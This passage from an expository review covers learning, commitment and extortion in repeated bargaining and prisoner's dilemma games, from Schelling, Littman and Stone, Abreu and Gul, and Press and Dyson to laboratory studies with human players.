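Gradually forgetting old observations works well when the opponent's strategy drifts. Work on data streams that Smyrnakis and Leslie cite favours discarding the old estimate after a sudden change. *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (2026) applies this idea to games played over many steps, with a procedure that restarts learning when it detects that the opponent has switched strategy.

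Suppose the learner in the demand game began with a count of one for each demand and has since seen thirty 3s. It resets its counts whenever it sees two demands in a row that it had each given less than a one in ten chance, and keeps only those two observations. When the opponent moves to 7, this learner loses two rounds and then asks for 3. But if the opponent plays 7 only twice and then returns to 3, the learner has discarded thirty good observations. It needs three or four rounds to work back up to a demand of 7, and gives up between 6 and 10 crowns in that time, depending on how it breaks ties.

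A single surprising offer can do the same damage to an agent that has too little history. Arnold (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE*, describes an entry to the same competition as Srivastava and Aqlan's. The agent estimated its opponent's patience as a discount factor, the fraction of its value that a payoff keeps when it comes one round later. One offer moved the estimate from 0.819 to 0.92, and the agent answered with a large concession. Its formula gave the proposer a share of (1 − δ′)/(1 − δδ′), where δ is the agent's own discount factor and δ′ the opponent's. If δ is 0.9, the change lowers the share from 69 to 47 percent. The opponents that triggered this were erratic rather than patient. Arnold then made the agent move its estimate only part of the way after each offer, which cut the average error from 0.053 to 0.023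 after three consistent offers by a rational opponent.

### Predicting well and earning less

In *Epistemic Social Learning*, Shukla, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026) compared ways of tracking a changing opponent. Their learner faced three opponents in twelve small games, each with three actions per player, for 1,000 rounds. The opponents switched behaviour every 200 rounds and sometimes at random in between. The researchers measured regret over the 100 rounds after a switch, defined as the expected payoff of a best response to the opponent's true behaviour minus the payoff the learner received.

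One of the four methods used a fixed set of behaviour types and allowed for the possibility that the opponent had just switched types. It predicted the opponents' actions after a switch better than the other three, but had the highest regret, 207.8. The paper's own method, which kept revising the types as it played, had the lowest, 163.0. The difference of about 45 has a 95 percent confidence interval from 34 to 56. However, this compares whole methods, each of which chose its own actions and so saw different data, and the games were artificial and did not include bargaining.

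In a demand game, an agent that predicts its opponent better can earn less. Suppose the opponent asks for 5 with probability 0.75 and for 6 with probability 0.25. Asking for 4 earns 4, while asking for 5 earns 3.75 on average, so 4 is the better demand. An agent that estimates the probability of a 5 at 0.82 expects to earn 4.1 by asking for 5, so it makes that demand. An agent that estimates that probability at 0.6 predicts worse by the usual measures but correctly asks for 4.

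Shukla and colleagues also varied the size of the change in the opponent's behaviour. Shifting 10 percent of the opponent's probability between actions changed the best response in 5 of 36 conditions, shifting 30 percent changed it in 10, and shifting 70 percent changed it in 26. Their method had its clearest advantage after the large shifts, while a rival method did best after the medium ones. An agent that reacts to every small change is therefore mostly reacting to changes that do not affect its best response.

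### A pattern that an average hides

No amount of data helps an agent whose model cannot represent the opponent's strategy. Suppose the opponent alternates between demanding 3 and 7. An agent that tracks only how often each demand occurs correctly finds that each occurs half the time. Demanding 7 earns 3.5 on average and demanding 3 earns 3, so the agent settles on 7 and clashes with the opponent every other round.

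An agent that keeps a separate row of counts for each possible last demand by the opponent learns that 7 follows 3 and 3 follows 7. It then alternates between 3 and 7 so that its demand is always compatible with the opponent's, and it averages 5 crowns a round. If every count starts at one, learning this takes about ten rounds. Once settled, the pattern earns 300 crowns over 60 rounds, against 210 for the frequency count. The opponent's average also rises, from 1.5 to 5 crowns a round, because its demands of 7 no longer clash with the agent's.

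Forgetting old observations fixes a stale model but makes this case worse. With λ = 0.9, the agent still asks for 7 every time. If λ is below 0.75, the latest observation outweighs the rest. The agent then asks for 3 after seeing a 7, just as the opponent drops to 3, and asks for 7 after seeing a 3, just as the opponent returns to 7. It earns 3 crowns only in every other round, an average of 1.5. The agent could easily conclude from its losses alone that the opponent keeps changing and that it should forget even faster.

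Learners can also create such patterns between themselves. *SMCL* (2016), which describes a tool for checking how learning algorithms behave in games, gives an example where agents that track how often each other's actions are played get stuck in a cycle, playing one pair of actions in odd rounds and another in even rounds.

### Optimising harder

None of these agents miscalculated. Each found the demand with the highest expected reward under its model, and for most of them the forecast was too high:

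| Model | Demand | Reward the agent expects | Reward it earns | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information, opponent at 7 | 5 | 2.78 | 0 | 3 |
| Spread too wide | 4 | 2.14 | 1.21 | 2.11 |
| Stale, just after the change | 7 | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| Blind to the alternation | 7 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 5 |

Maximising contributes to the overestimates because, when a model is wrong about several demands, the optimiser tends to pick one whose chances the model overestimates. With the wide spread, the forecast for a demand of 3 was almost exactly right and the forecast for 4 was nearly double the true value, and the optimiser chose 4. The error is harder to detect against the alternating opponent, because the agent receives what it expected and so has no sign in its earnings that 5 was available.

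To show the effect of optimising harder, we can have the uninformed agent choose each demand with probability proportional to exp(*k* × expected reward). At *k* = 0 it chooses at random, and at very large *k* it always takes the best-looking demand. Shukla and colleagues' learners chose their actions this way, with *k* = 2. Against the rule that always demands 7, the random chooser earns 0.67 crowns a round because it sometimes demands 3 or less. The agent earns 0.55 at *k* = 1, 0.14 at *k* = 5, and nothing when it always takes the best-looking demand.

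Planning further ahead with a wrong opponent model can also produce a losing demand. Suppose the agent expects its opponent to lower its demand after every clash, so that demanding 7 for ten rounds looks better than settling for 5, but the opponent always demands 5. An agent that plans one round ahead demands 5 and earns 50 crowns over the ten rounds, because its plan doesn't depend on how the opponent reacts to a clash. An agent that plans all ten rounds with the same model keeps demanding more than 5 and earns nothing.

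A milder version of this problem appears in robotics-style control tasks. *HaM-World* (2026) reports tests of a system that learns a model of a simulated task and plans with it, re-planning after every real observation. With the learned model held fixed, lengthening the plan from 6 steps to 20 lowered returns on three of four tasks, by 8.8 to 85.8 percent. The best length lay between 6 and 14 steps, so some extra planning did help. *POMRL* (2022) builds on an earlier analysis in which Jiang and colleagues found that the best planning horizon is shorter when the agent has little data to estimate its model from.

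Optimising against the model also does not collect the evidence that would correct it. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) proves that a learner's estimate approaches the opponent's true strategy if the learner keeps gathering observations that pin that strategy down, and notes that best-responding to the current estimate does not guarantee such observations. The demand game is easier than the games in that paper because both demands become public after every round. But the one-round planner in the last example always asks for 5, so it never observes how its opponent reacts to a clash.

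Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, separated language models' ability to infer an opponent's beliefs from their ability to act on them, using a repeated game of hide-and-seek with two places to hide. Against an opponent that modelled how others learn, the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 lost 13.0 points a match as the seeker and 16.1 as the hider, while the 3-billion-parameter version lost 4.9 and 11.1. More reasoning effort brought no consistent gain either. The researchers then gave GPT-5.4 the opponent's actual beliefs at each decision, read from the simulator. Over 54 decisions from six matches, the share in which it chose the best action rose from 66.7 to 96.3 percent.

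## Why refusing to adapt can pay against someone who adapts

Being unable to lower a demand can be an advantage in bargaining. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, asked why anyone makes the last concession when each side would take less than it is asking for. He answered that people concede when they believe the other side won't. If a bargainer gives up the freedom to concede and makes sure the other side knows it, the other side must either accept the demand or get no deal.

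In Schelling's example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. Refusing to go higher has little effect if the seller knows that the buyer would pay more. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person and must forfeit $5,000 if the price is above $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost the buyer $22,000 in total, more than the house is worth to them. The seller can see this, and accepts $16,000 if that is better than no sale.

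The bet works only if it is hard to undo. Otherwise the seller could offer the third person a small sum to cancel it and threaten to sell at $16,000 if the offer is refused, which would leave the third person with nothing. The seller also has to know about the bet, since a negotiator gains nothing by giving up flexibility if the other side can't see it. Schelling suggested that union leaders may use the same tactic when they stir up their members before a wage negotiation, because the employer then knows the leaders could lose their posts by settling for less. A government can gain in a similar way if the law fixes its position and the legislature won't meet again in time to change it.

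Schelling's essay became a chapter of his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*. *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson, 2009) reports that the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten credited the book with first pointing out how much depends on whether a player can make firm commitments.

### What a fixed demand earns from a learner

A fixed heuristic needs no bet or law to hold it to its demand, because it has no procedure for giving way. It can't announce this in the demand game, so the other player can find out only by losing rounds and learning from them. A rule that always demands 7 therefore does well against a learner but earns nothing from an optimiser that never updates its model.

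The table compares how fixed demands from 5 to 9 perform against a learner that plans one round ahead and starts with a count of one for each demand.

| Rule's demand in every round | Rounds lost before the learner gives way | Rule earns from the learner in 60 rounds | Learner earns | Rule earns from an opponent who always demands 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| 6 | 1 | 354 | 236 | 0 |
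| 7 | 2 | 406 | 174 | 0 |
| 8 | 5 | 440 | 110 | 0 |
| 9 | 16 | 396 | 44 | 0 |

The learner gives in quickly to a demand of 6, because it can still earn 4, and slowly to a demand of 9, because giving in earns it only 1. After 16 losses to the demand of 9, demands of 5 and 1 look equally good to the learner, and in the table it is assumed to choose 1, the safer demand. In the long run, a commitment to 9 earns close to the Stackelberg value of 9 crowns a round, but it earns more in total than a commitment to 8 only if the game lasts more than 104 rounds.

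Demanding more than 5 is risky for a player who does not know the opponent. Suppose some opponents are learners of this kind and the rest always ask for 5. Demanding 5 earns 300 crowns from either. Demanding 7 earns 406 from the learners and nothing from the rest, so it earns more on average only if at least 74 percent of opponents are learners. The threshold is 85 percent for a demand of 6 and 68 percent for a demand of 8.

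### Bully and Godfather

In *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games*, Littman and Stone (2002) tested this kind of stubbornness against learners in four small games. Their interest came from US radio spectrum auctions, where bidders are not allowed to make deals with each other but can still make threats. If one bidder goes after a licence that a rival wants, the rival can bid up the licences the first bidder wants. Littman and Stone wrote two strategies for a player who expects its opponent to adapt.

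For each of its actions, *Bully* works out the other player's best response. It then picks the action that leaves it best off given that response, and repeats it whatever the other player does. In the demand game, Bully would always demand 9.

*Godfather* picks a pair of actions, one for each player, that gives both more than their *security level*, the payoff a player can guarantee itself whatever the other does. It plays its half of the pair as long as the other player plays the other half. If the other player deviates, Godfather spends the next round playing whatever holds that player to its security level. In the demand game the security level is 1, since a demand of 1 is compatible with any demand the other player can make. Godfather could aim for an even split there, demanding 5 as long as the other player does and 9 in the round after any other demand.

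The opponents were two versions of *Q-learning*, a standard method in which an agent keeps a running estimate of what each action pays. After taking action *i* in state *x*, receiving a payoff *r* and arriving in state *y*, the agent revises its estimate as follows:

$$Q(x,i) \leftarrow 0.1\,\Big(r + 0.9\,\max_{i'} Q(y,i')\Big) + 0.9\,Q(x,i)$$

Each estimate moves a tenth of the way towards the latest payoff plus the discounted value of what the agent can get afterwards. The simpler learner has only one state, so it remembers nothing apart from its estimates. The other learner uses its own previous action as the state, so it can learn that the same action yields different payoffs depending on what it did before. Both took a random action about one time in ten and otherwise chose the action with the highest estimate. Each pairing played 30,000 rounds. Littman and Stone averaged the payoffs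 over the last 5,000 and ran the experiment 100 times.

In every game the players choose between cooperating and defecting. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, and the games differ in what happens when only one defects. In *chicken*, which takes its name from the contest in which two drivers head for each other and the one who swerves loses, the defector gets 3.5 and the cooperator 1.5. In the *prisoner's dilemma* the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. In the *assurance* game the defector gets 2 and the cooperator 0, so it matters most that the two players match. (In the fourth game cooperating is always better, and every pairing cooperated.)

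| Pairing | Chicken | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two simpler learners | 2.452 | 1.179 | 1.431 |
| Two learners that remember their last action | 2.868 | 1.204 | 1.662 |
| Bully against the simpler learner | 3.375 | 1.202 | 2.850 |
| Bully against the learner that remembers | 3.374 | 1.198 | 2.850 |
| Godfather against the simpler learner | 2.849 | 1.383 | 1.387 |
| Godfather against the learner that remembers | 2.948 | 2.947 | 2.805 |

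Chicken is the closest of these games to the demand game, because the best reply to an aggressive opponent is to give way. Bully defects every time. Against it, the simpler learner gets 1.5 by cooperating and only 1 by defecting, so it learns to cooperate and defects only when it picks a random action, in about one round in twenty. This accounts exactly for Bully's average payoff of 0.95 × 3.5 + 0.05 × 1 = 3.375. The learner averages about 1.475. When two simpler learners play each other, one usually ends up giving way and chance decides which, so they average 2.452.

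In the prisoner's dilemma, Bully gains almost nothing by refusing to adapt. Defecting is the best response to either action, so Bully defects too and both players end up near 1. Godfather becomes *tit for tat*, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. It averages 2.947 with the learner that remembers its last action, the only pairing in this game that reaches mutual cooperation. The simpler learner keeps no record of what it did in the previous round, so it cannot connect the punishment with its own defection. Schelling had similarly argued that a threat cannot deter a person who is unable to understand it. Littman and Stone add that an agent could sometimes gain by convincing others that it cannot understand threats and so is not worth threatening.

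Refusing to adapt helped both sides in the assurance game. Two simpler learners often got stuck on defecting, but Bully kept cooperating until the learner did too. Bully earned 2.85 and the learner about 2.95.

The opponents in these experiments learned the payoff of each action by trying both, and so found the best response to Bully. But they had no estimate of how the other player would react if they held out. Such an estimate would not help against Bully, because Bully never gives way and no one can get more than 1.5 a round from it. It would be useful against a player who is only pretending to be stubborn, or who is also learning. Littman and Stone also thought that someone who knew the exact learning rule might do better than tit for tat in the prisoner's dilemma by teaching the simpler learner to cooperate, exploiting it for several rounds and then teaching it again.

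### Stubborn and responsive bargainers in a population

*The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior* (Ellingsen, 1997) examines whether bargainers who always give way, and so attract exploitation, disappear from a population in which people copy whatever earns the most. The model has two kinds of bargainer. An *obstinate* bargainer makes the same demand of everyone. A *responsive* bargainer recognises the other's strategy and adapts to it, taking whatever an obstinate bargainer leaves and splitting the sum evenly with another responsive one. Responsive bargainers in this model never misjudge an opponent, so none of their losses come from a wrong opponent model.

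When everyone knows the size of the sum, evolution favours obstinate bargainers who insist on at least half, and the only stable outcome is an equal split. Suppose pairs of people bargain over 10 crowns. Some always ask for 5 and the rest are responsive, so everybody earns 5. A newcomer who always asks for all 10 gets nothing from those who insist on 5 and everything from the responsive ones. If more than half the population is responsive, the newcomer earns more than 5 on average, and others copy the newcomer. If less than half is responsive, the newcomer earns less than everyone else and nobody copies them.

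Flexibility does better when the sum varies a lot. Ellingsen found that responsive bargainers then survive alongside obstinate ones who make greedy demands, and that some negotiations end in conflict. This is probably because a demand fixed in advance can turn out to be too large for the sum available, while a responsive bargainer can still take what is left. But Khan (2018) notes in *Evolutionary stability of behavioural rules in bargaining* that with only some variation in the sum, Ellingsen's stable population consists entirely of people who insist on half.

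Khan also analysed populations in which everybody reacts to a sample of past demands, for instance by imitating or best-responding to them. He found that such a population can settle only in a state where each person keeps making the same demand, as though following a fixed rule. The only state in which no new way of reacting earns more than the existing ones is the one where everyone asks for half.

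These results describe where a population settles, but simulations show that it may not stay there. Dawid and Dermietzel (2004), in *How Robust is the Equal Split Norm?*, simulated 100 bargainers who met in random pairs for 50,000 periods and occasionally copied a successful strategy. In 1% of copying decisions, the bargainer switched to a random strategy instead. When Dawid and Dermietzel allowed only obstinate strategies, almost everyone soon asked for half and kept doing so. When they added the responsive strategy, the equal split emerged but repeatedly broke down. In one run it held for more than 20,000 periods and then collapsed for almost 10,000.

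As long as everyone is either responsive or asking for half, the two strategies earn the same, so their shares drift at random. Once there were many responsive bargainers, a few others who happened to demand the whole sum made large profits, and the rest copied them. Soon almost everyone was demanding everything, so deals failed and earnings fell close to zero. Groups with compatible demands, some asking for more than half and some for less, then formed and broke up several times before the equal split returned.

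The damage depended on how the bargainers copied one another. When all 100 revised their strategies together every 50 periods and each copied the best of only five others, the average payoff was 0.297 of the sum, where 0.5 is the maximum. When they copied the best in the whole population, it was 0.46. Faster copying made the collapses more frequent but much shorter. Dawid and Dermietzel therefore warn against relying only on mathematical stability results, which leave out these details of copying.

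### Passing for stubborn

Ellingsen's responsive bargainers know for certain whom they are facing. Real bargainers usually don't, so a flexible one can pretend to be stubborn. Myerson analysed the simplest case in a 1991 textbook. Two players take turns to make offers, and there is a small chance that one of them is a *stubborn type*, who always demands a certain share and never accepts less. Even if that player is flexible, they can get almost all of the share the stubborn type demands, provided that both players are patient.

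*Reputational Bargaining* (Fanning and Wolitzky, 2020) explains that an opponent who refuses a player's demand must be hoping the player will soon back down. Each time the player doesn't, the opponent thinks it more likely that the player is stubborn, and an opponent who becomes certain of this gives in. So there is some last date by which the opponent gives in. Holding out shortly before that date makes sense only if the player is very likely to back down in the little time left. This can't stay true, because each time the player fails to back down, they are less likely to be flexible at all. If the players can make offers frequently, the opponent therefore gives in almost immediately.

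In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) allowed either player to be stubborn. Each player announces a demand, and if the demands are incompatible, both wait until one concedes and takes what the other's demand leaves. Stubborn players never concede. Flexible players can concede at any moment, and lose by waiting because a later payoff is worth less to them. Abreu and Gul proved that when offers are frequent, a player who shows any flexibility does about as badly as one who concedes completely. The only real decision left for a flexible player is how long to pretend to be stubborn.

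Suppose each player has demanded 6 of the 10 crowns, and a payoff loses 5 percent of its value for each day of delay. A player who concedes now gets 4 crowns. Waiting for a day costs 5 percent of this, which is 0.2 crowns. If the opponent concedes in the meantime, waiting brings in 2 crowns more, the difference between 6 and 4. Let λ be the rate at which the opponent concedes. Waiting is worth exactly what it costs if 2λ = 0.2, so λ is 0.1, or about a 10 percent chance each day. If the opponent conceded faster than this, a flexible player would always wait. If the opponent conceded more slowly, a flexible player would give up straight away. A drawn-out contest can continue only if each player concedes at the rate that leaves the other indifferent. In general,

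$$\lambda_j = \frac{r_i\,(1-\alpha_j)}{\alpha_i+\alpha_j-1},$$

where α<sub>i</sub> and α<sub>j</sub> are the shares that the two players demand and *r<sub>i</sub>* is the rate at which delay reduces the value of player *i*'s payoff. The rate at which *j* concedes depends on how impatient *i* is, and does not depend on *j*'s own impatience.

Only flexible players concede, so the longer a player holds out, the more likely they are to be stubborn. If the chance of being stubborn was *z* at the start, it is *z*e<sup>λt</sup> after *t* days. In the example, it rises from 10 percent to 20 percent after one week, 41 percent after two and 82 percent after three. It reaches 100 percent after 23 days, by which time any flexible player has conceded.

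The players gain nothing from the pretence in this example. Each is indifferent between conceding now and later, so a flexible player expects to earn 4 crowns. An immediate even split would have given each of them 5, and they lose the difference through delay.

A player who asks for less has an advantage. Suppose one player demands 6 crowns and the other 7, with everything else unchanged. The formula gives a concession rate of 0.067 a day for the player who demands 6 and 0.05 for the player who demands 7. At those rates, the more modest player would look certain to be stubborn after about 35 days and the greedier one after 46. The two dates have to coincide, because a flexible player who is sure of facing a stubborn one concedes at once, and the other player, expecting this, would stop conceding shortly beforehand. They coincide if the greedier player concedes at the start with a probability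 of 44 percent, because a greedy player who has not conceded then looks more stubborn from the beginning. The modest player then expects to earn 4.3 crowns and the greedier one 4.

If the initial chance of being stubborn is 1 percent instead of 10, the greedier player concedes at the start with a probability of 68 percent, and this probability approaches 100 percent as stubborn players become rarer. So when almost nobody is really stubborn, a player does better by imitating a stubborn player whose demand is moderate. How much a player can safely insist on depends on patience. Abreu and Gul found that, as stubborn players become rarer, player *i*'s share approaches *r<sub>j</sub>*/(*r<sub>i</sub>* + *r<sub>j</sub>*), where *r* is a player's discount rate, provided that the stubborn types make a wide enough range of demands. Two equally patient players each get half. If one player discounts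 the future by 5 percent a day and the other by 10 percent, the more patient player gets two thirds.

Sanktjohanser (2022), in *Optimally Stubborn*, showed that this prediction depends on Abreu and Gul's assumption that stubborn players don't choose their demands. If they can choose their opening demand but still can't retreat from it, almost any division or length of delay can occur, even when stubborn players are very rare. This is because what people infer from a demand is no longer fixed, so a player can do better with an unattractive demand than an attractive one if others take the first as a sign of stubbornness and the second as a sign of flexibility. Her example is a political leader who privately knows whether backing down would be politically damaging at home, and chooses what to demand with that in mind.

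People do imitate stubborn bargainers. Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and reputation*, ran Abreu and Gul's game in the laboratory with some bargainers whose demands were fixed. As the theory predicts, participants copied these demands. Some instead opened with a demand that gave the stubborn type what it wanted. However, participants made aggressive demands more often and took longer to settle than the model predicts. In a similar experiment reported in *Gender differences in bargaining with asymmetric information* (Malik, Mihm and colleagues), men were more likely than women to imitate the stubborn types, but only when players did not know each other's gender.

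### When both sides hold out

Commitment works by leaving the other side to decide whether there is a deal, so it fails if the other side has also committed. Schelling imagined bargainers who negotiate by letter and whose offers become final when signed. If their letters cross in the post, both are bound to incompatible positions and there is no sale. The advantage may go to a bargainer known to be unreachable, because the other side's letter can't deter them and the other side knows that only its own restraint can prevent a deadlock.

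In the demand game, neither player sees the other's demand before choosing, so both can always commit to demands that are incompatible. Two rules that always demand 7 earn nothing from each other however long they play, although either could have 3 crowns a round by giving way. Levin (2006) points out in *Bargaining and Reputation* that in Abreu and Gul's model, the chance that both players are stubborn and never agree is the product of the initial probabilities that each is stubborn. With a 10 percent chance on each side, this happens in one negotiation out of a hundred. The chance is small only because most players who hold out are pretending to be stubborn, which a fixed heuristic does not do.

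Two players who understand all this have a reason to delay learning. Littman and Stone expect clever opponents in chicken to hold out as long as possible, hoping the other adapts first. Two Bullies would defect forever and earn 1 each, though either could earn 1.5 by giving way. Two Godfathers would cooperate and earn 3 each, so Littman and Stone suggest that Godfather may be the safer choice, even though it earns less than Bully against a learner. But if Godfather meets Bully, it responds to the first defection by defecting, Bully never stops, and both earn 1 from the second round on.

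## Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, neither of Littman and Stone's strategies earned more against a learner than the 3 a round from mutual cooperation. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that a fixed rule can do better. Their rules depend only on the last round, yet they force a relation between the two players' long-run scores, whatever the other player does. A player can use such a rule to take most of the gains from cooperation, which Press and Dyson call extortion.

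### How a rule can fix the ratio of two scores

The payoffs are the same as in Littman and Stone's version: 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and otherwise 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator. Write P for the payoff when both defect, which is 1 here. A player's surplus is whatever it earns above P. An extortioner's rule guarantees that, on average over a long game,

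$$\text{own score} - P = \chi \times (\text{other's score} - P),$$

where χ is the extortion factor. With χ = 3, the extortioner's surplus is always three times the other player's.

Press and Dyson proved this with a determinant that their rules make equal to zero, hence the name *zero-determinant strategies*. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, give a simpler proof. The extortioner's probability of cooperating stays between 0 and 1, so over a long game its changes from round to round average out to zero. The extortioner makes each change proportional to its own surplus minus χ times the other player's in the round just played. That difference must therefore also average zero, which is the relation above.

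For χ = 3, the rule works out as follows:

| Last round | Extortioner got | Other got | Own surplus − 3 × other's | Divided by 26 | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3 | 3 | −4 | −2/13 | 1 − 2/13 = 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 0 | 5 | −13 | −1/2 | 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 |
| Only the other cooperated | 5 | 0 | 7 | 7/26 | 0 + 7/26 = 7/26 |
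| Both defected | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The divisor of 26 is arbitrary, since any divisor of 13 or more keeps the probabilities between 0 and 1 and gives the same ratio of scores.

This argument holds whatever strategy the other player uses. Press and Dyson also proved that a longer memory doesn't help against an opponent who remembers only the last round. For any strategy with a longer memory, some strategy that uses only the last round would produce the same scores against that opponent.

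A player can also use the method to hold the other's score at any value between 1 and 3, but can't fix its own. Tit for tat is the special case of extortion with χ = 1, in which both players get equal scores.

### Why a payoff-climber gives in

The relation fixes the ratio of the two surpluses, and the other player's behaviour determines their size. Suppose the other player faces the extortioner in the table above and cooperates at random in a given share of rounds.

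| Other player cooperates in | Other player earns | Extortioner earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0% of rounds | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 1.28 | 1.83 |
| 50% | 1.52 | 2.56 |
| 75% | 1.73 | 3.20 |
| 100% | 1.91 | 3.73 |

Against an extortioner, a player that considers only its own payoff earns more the more it cooperates. Even when it always cooperates, the extortioner defects in 4 rounds out of 11.

Press and Dyson simulated such a player against an extortioner with χ = 5. It began by always defecting, then made small changes to its cooperation probabilities in directions that raised its score. They ran this ten times, varying how easily each probability could change. Every run ended with the extortioner on 3.94 and the other player on 1.59, the highest scores each can reach at that factor. They didn't prove that this always happens, but they saw the same result in a much larger number of runs.

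As χ grows, the extortioner's best score approaches 4.33, but the other player's approaches 1, so the other player has less and less reason to cooperate.

### What a model of the other's mind adds

An accurate opponent model of the kind described so far doesn't protect a player from extortion. A player that knows the extortioner's four probabilities exactly and plans many rounds ahead will calculate that full cooperation earns the most, and will give in sooner than a learner would. The probabilities leave out what the extortioner would do if its rule stopped earning it a good score.

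Press and Dyson therefore distinguish a player that only adjusts to its payoffs from one with a *theory of mind*, which understands that the opponent also has a strategy and might change it. For the second kind of player, extortion becomes an ultimatum game, because refusing the unfair split leaves both sides worse off. Compared with giving in, always defecting against an extortioner with χ = 3 lowers the player's payoff by 0.91 a round and the extortioner's by 2.73.

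Whether refusing is worthwhile depends on the chance that the extortioner will back down. Suppose 60 rounds remain and a player refuses for ten of them, giving up about 9 points. If the extortioner then agrees to cooperate on equal terms, the player earns 3 points a round instead of 1.91 for the other 50 rounds, a gain of about 55 points. Refusing is therefore worthwhile if the player puts the chance of this at more than one in six. Against a rule that nobody will ever revise, the chance is zero, and Press and Dyson call resistance "futile" in this case.

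The extortioner also has to judge whether the other player merely adapts or has a theory of mind. Press and Dyson advise leaving the rule in place against a player who merely adapts. Against one with a theory of mind, the extortioner should watch for signs of refusal and perhaps lower χ, even down to 1.

### People who won't cooperate with an extortioner

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), 60 students each played 60 rounds against one of four computer programs. The students did not know how long the game would last or what kind of opponent they faced. Two of the programs were extortioners, with χ = 3 and χ = 1.5. The other two were *generous*. They applied the same method to the payoff for mutual cooperation, which was 3, so a program's shortfall below 3 was χ times the student's and it never ended up ahead.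 Against all four programs, a student earned the most by always cooperating.

| Program | Students | Program's average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion (χ = 3) | 16 | €0.192 |
| Mild extortion (χ = 1.5) | 14 | €0.208 |
| Mild generosity (χ = 1.5) | 14 | €0.235 |
| Strong generosity (χ = 3) | 16 | €0.237 |

The extortionate programs earned more than the students they played, as the theory guarantees, but the generous programs earned over 18 percent more than the extortionate ones. Students cooperated in 34.2 percent of rounds against extortionate programs and in 67.7 percent against generous ones. Against generous programs, cooperation rose from 53 percent in the first ten rounds to 76 percent in the last ten. Against extortionate programs it rose only from 30 to 40 percent, a rise that could be due to chance, and a third of students did not cooperate at all in the last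 ten rounds.

A student who cooperated in 10 percent fewer rounds with the strong extortioner lost about 1.1 cents a round and cost the program 2.9 cents. Hilbe and colleagues interpret the refusal to cooperate as punishment, and more than half of the participants said afterwards that a concern for equality had affected their decisions. The students may also have needed more time to discover that cooperation paid, although they learned to cooperate with the generous programs, which were just as complicated.

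The data also fit a simpler explanation, that students mostly copied the program's last move. They cooperated 81 percent of the time after it had cooperated and 22 percent of the time after it had defected. Someone who plays this way will cooperate little with an extortioner, which defects often, even without any theory of how it chooses its moves.

### Longer games against a known computer

In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) repeated the experiment with 256 students and the two strong programs. Half of the students played about 60 rounds and half about 500. Within each half, the researchers told some students that their opponent was a fixed computer program and others only that it was fixed. Each combination of program, game length and information had 32 students.

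Extortion earned more than generosity only in the long games where students knew they were playing a computer. In those games the extortioner averaged 2.943 a round and the generous program 2.263. Half of the extortioners averaged more than 3, which no generous program can do. Students cooperated with the two programs at similar rates, 68 and 65 percent. Their cooperation with the extortioner rose from 56 percent in the first hundred rounds to 76 percent in the last hundred. In the last 60 rounds the extortioner averaged 3.127, short of the 3.73 it would earn from a student who always cooperated.

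In short games where students knew their opponent was a computer, the extortionate and generous programs earned about the same. When students didn't know this, the generous program earned more in both short and long games. In those long games, students cooperated less with the extortionate program over time, so a lack of practice can't be the whole reason that people resist extortion.

Telling people that they face a fixed program removes both the hope that refusing will change the opponent's behaviour and the person they might want to punish for being unfair. Wang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, since people may expect less fairness from a machine, but their design can't separate the two. They also leave open whether people would treat a human with a fixed strategy the same way.

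### When people extort each other

A player can knowingly give in to an extortioner only if they can see what the extortioner is committed to. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, tested this with a trust game. The first player gains by cooperating as long as the second cooperates more than a quarter of the time. In any single round, the second player does at least as well by defecting, but can extort by cooperating only sometimes. Players had new partners each round. In one version, first players saw how often their current partner had cooperated in all earlier rounds, and in the other they saw only what the partner had done in the last round.

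The payoff for mutual cooperation was 4. When first players could see the full frequency, 10 of the 29 second players averaged more than 4. In a variant where people submitted their strategies in advance, 17 of 29 did. When first players saw only the last action, none of the 27 second players averaged more than 4 in either variant.

A first player who sees only a second player's last action can't tell whether that player cooperates three times out of four or never. First players who trust everyone give second players a reason to defect every time. If first players trust only those who cooperated last time, a second player who defects loses the next round's trust. Neither approach gives second players a reason to cooperate at a steady rate of 75 percent, which was their most common choice when their full record was visible.

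All the first players who saw the full record tolerated some extortion, and about a fifth accepted the least favourable rate possible, 25 percent. D'Arcangelo and colleagues point out that people accept such unequal splits much less often in the ultimatum game. Changing partners may have made first players more tolerant, because a player who refused was unlikely to be the one to benefit if the extortioner reformed.

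In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, people rarely extort unless they are rewarded beyond the game's payoffs. Becks and Milinski (2019), in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, had pairs of students play 49 rounds. With no bonus, they cooperated 55 percent of the time and some behaved like generous players. In other pairs, a player could win €10 extra by finishing at least 10 percent ahead of the partner, and cooperation was only 35 percent. The players who behaved like extortioners didn't give way when their partners defected in protest. Not counting the bonus, they earned less than the generous-like players, so extortion was profitable only because of the bonus.

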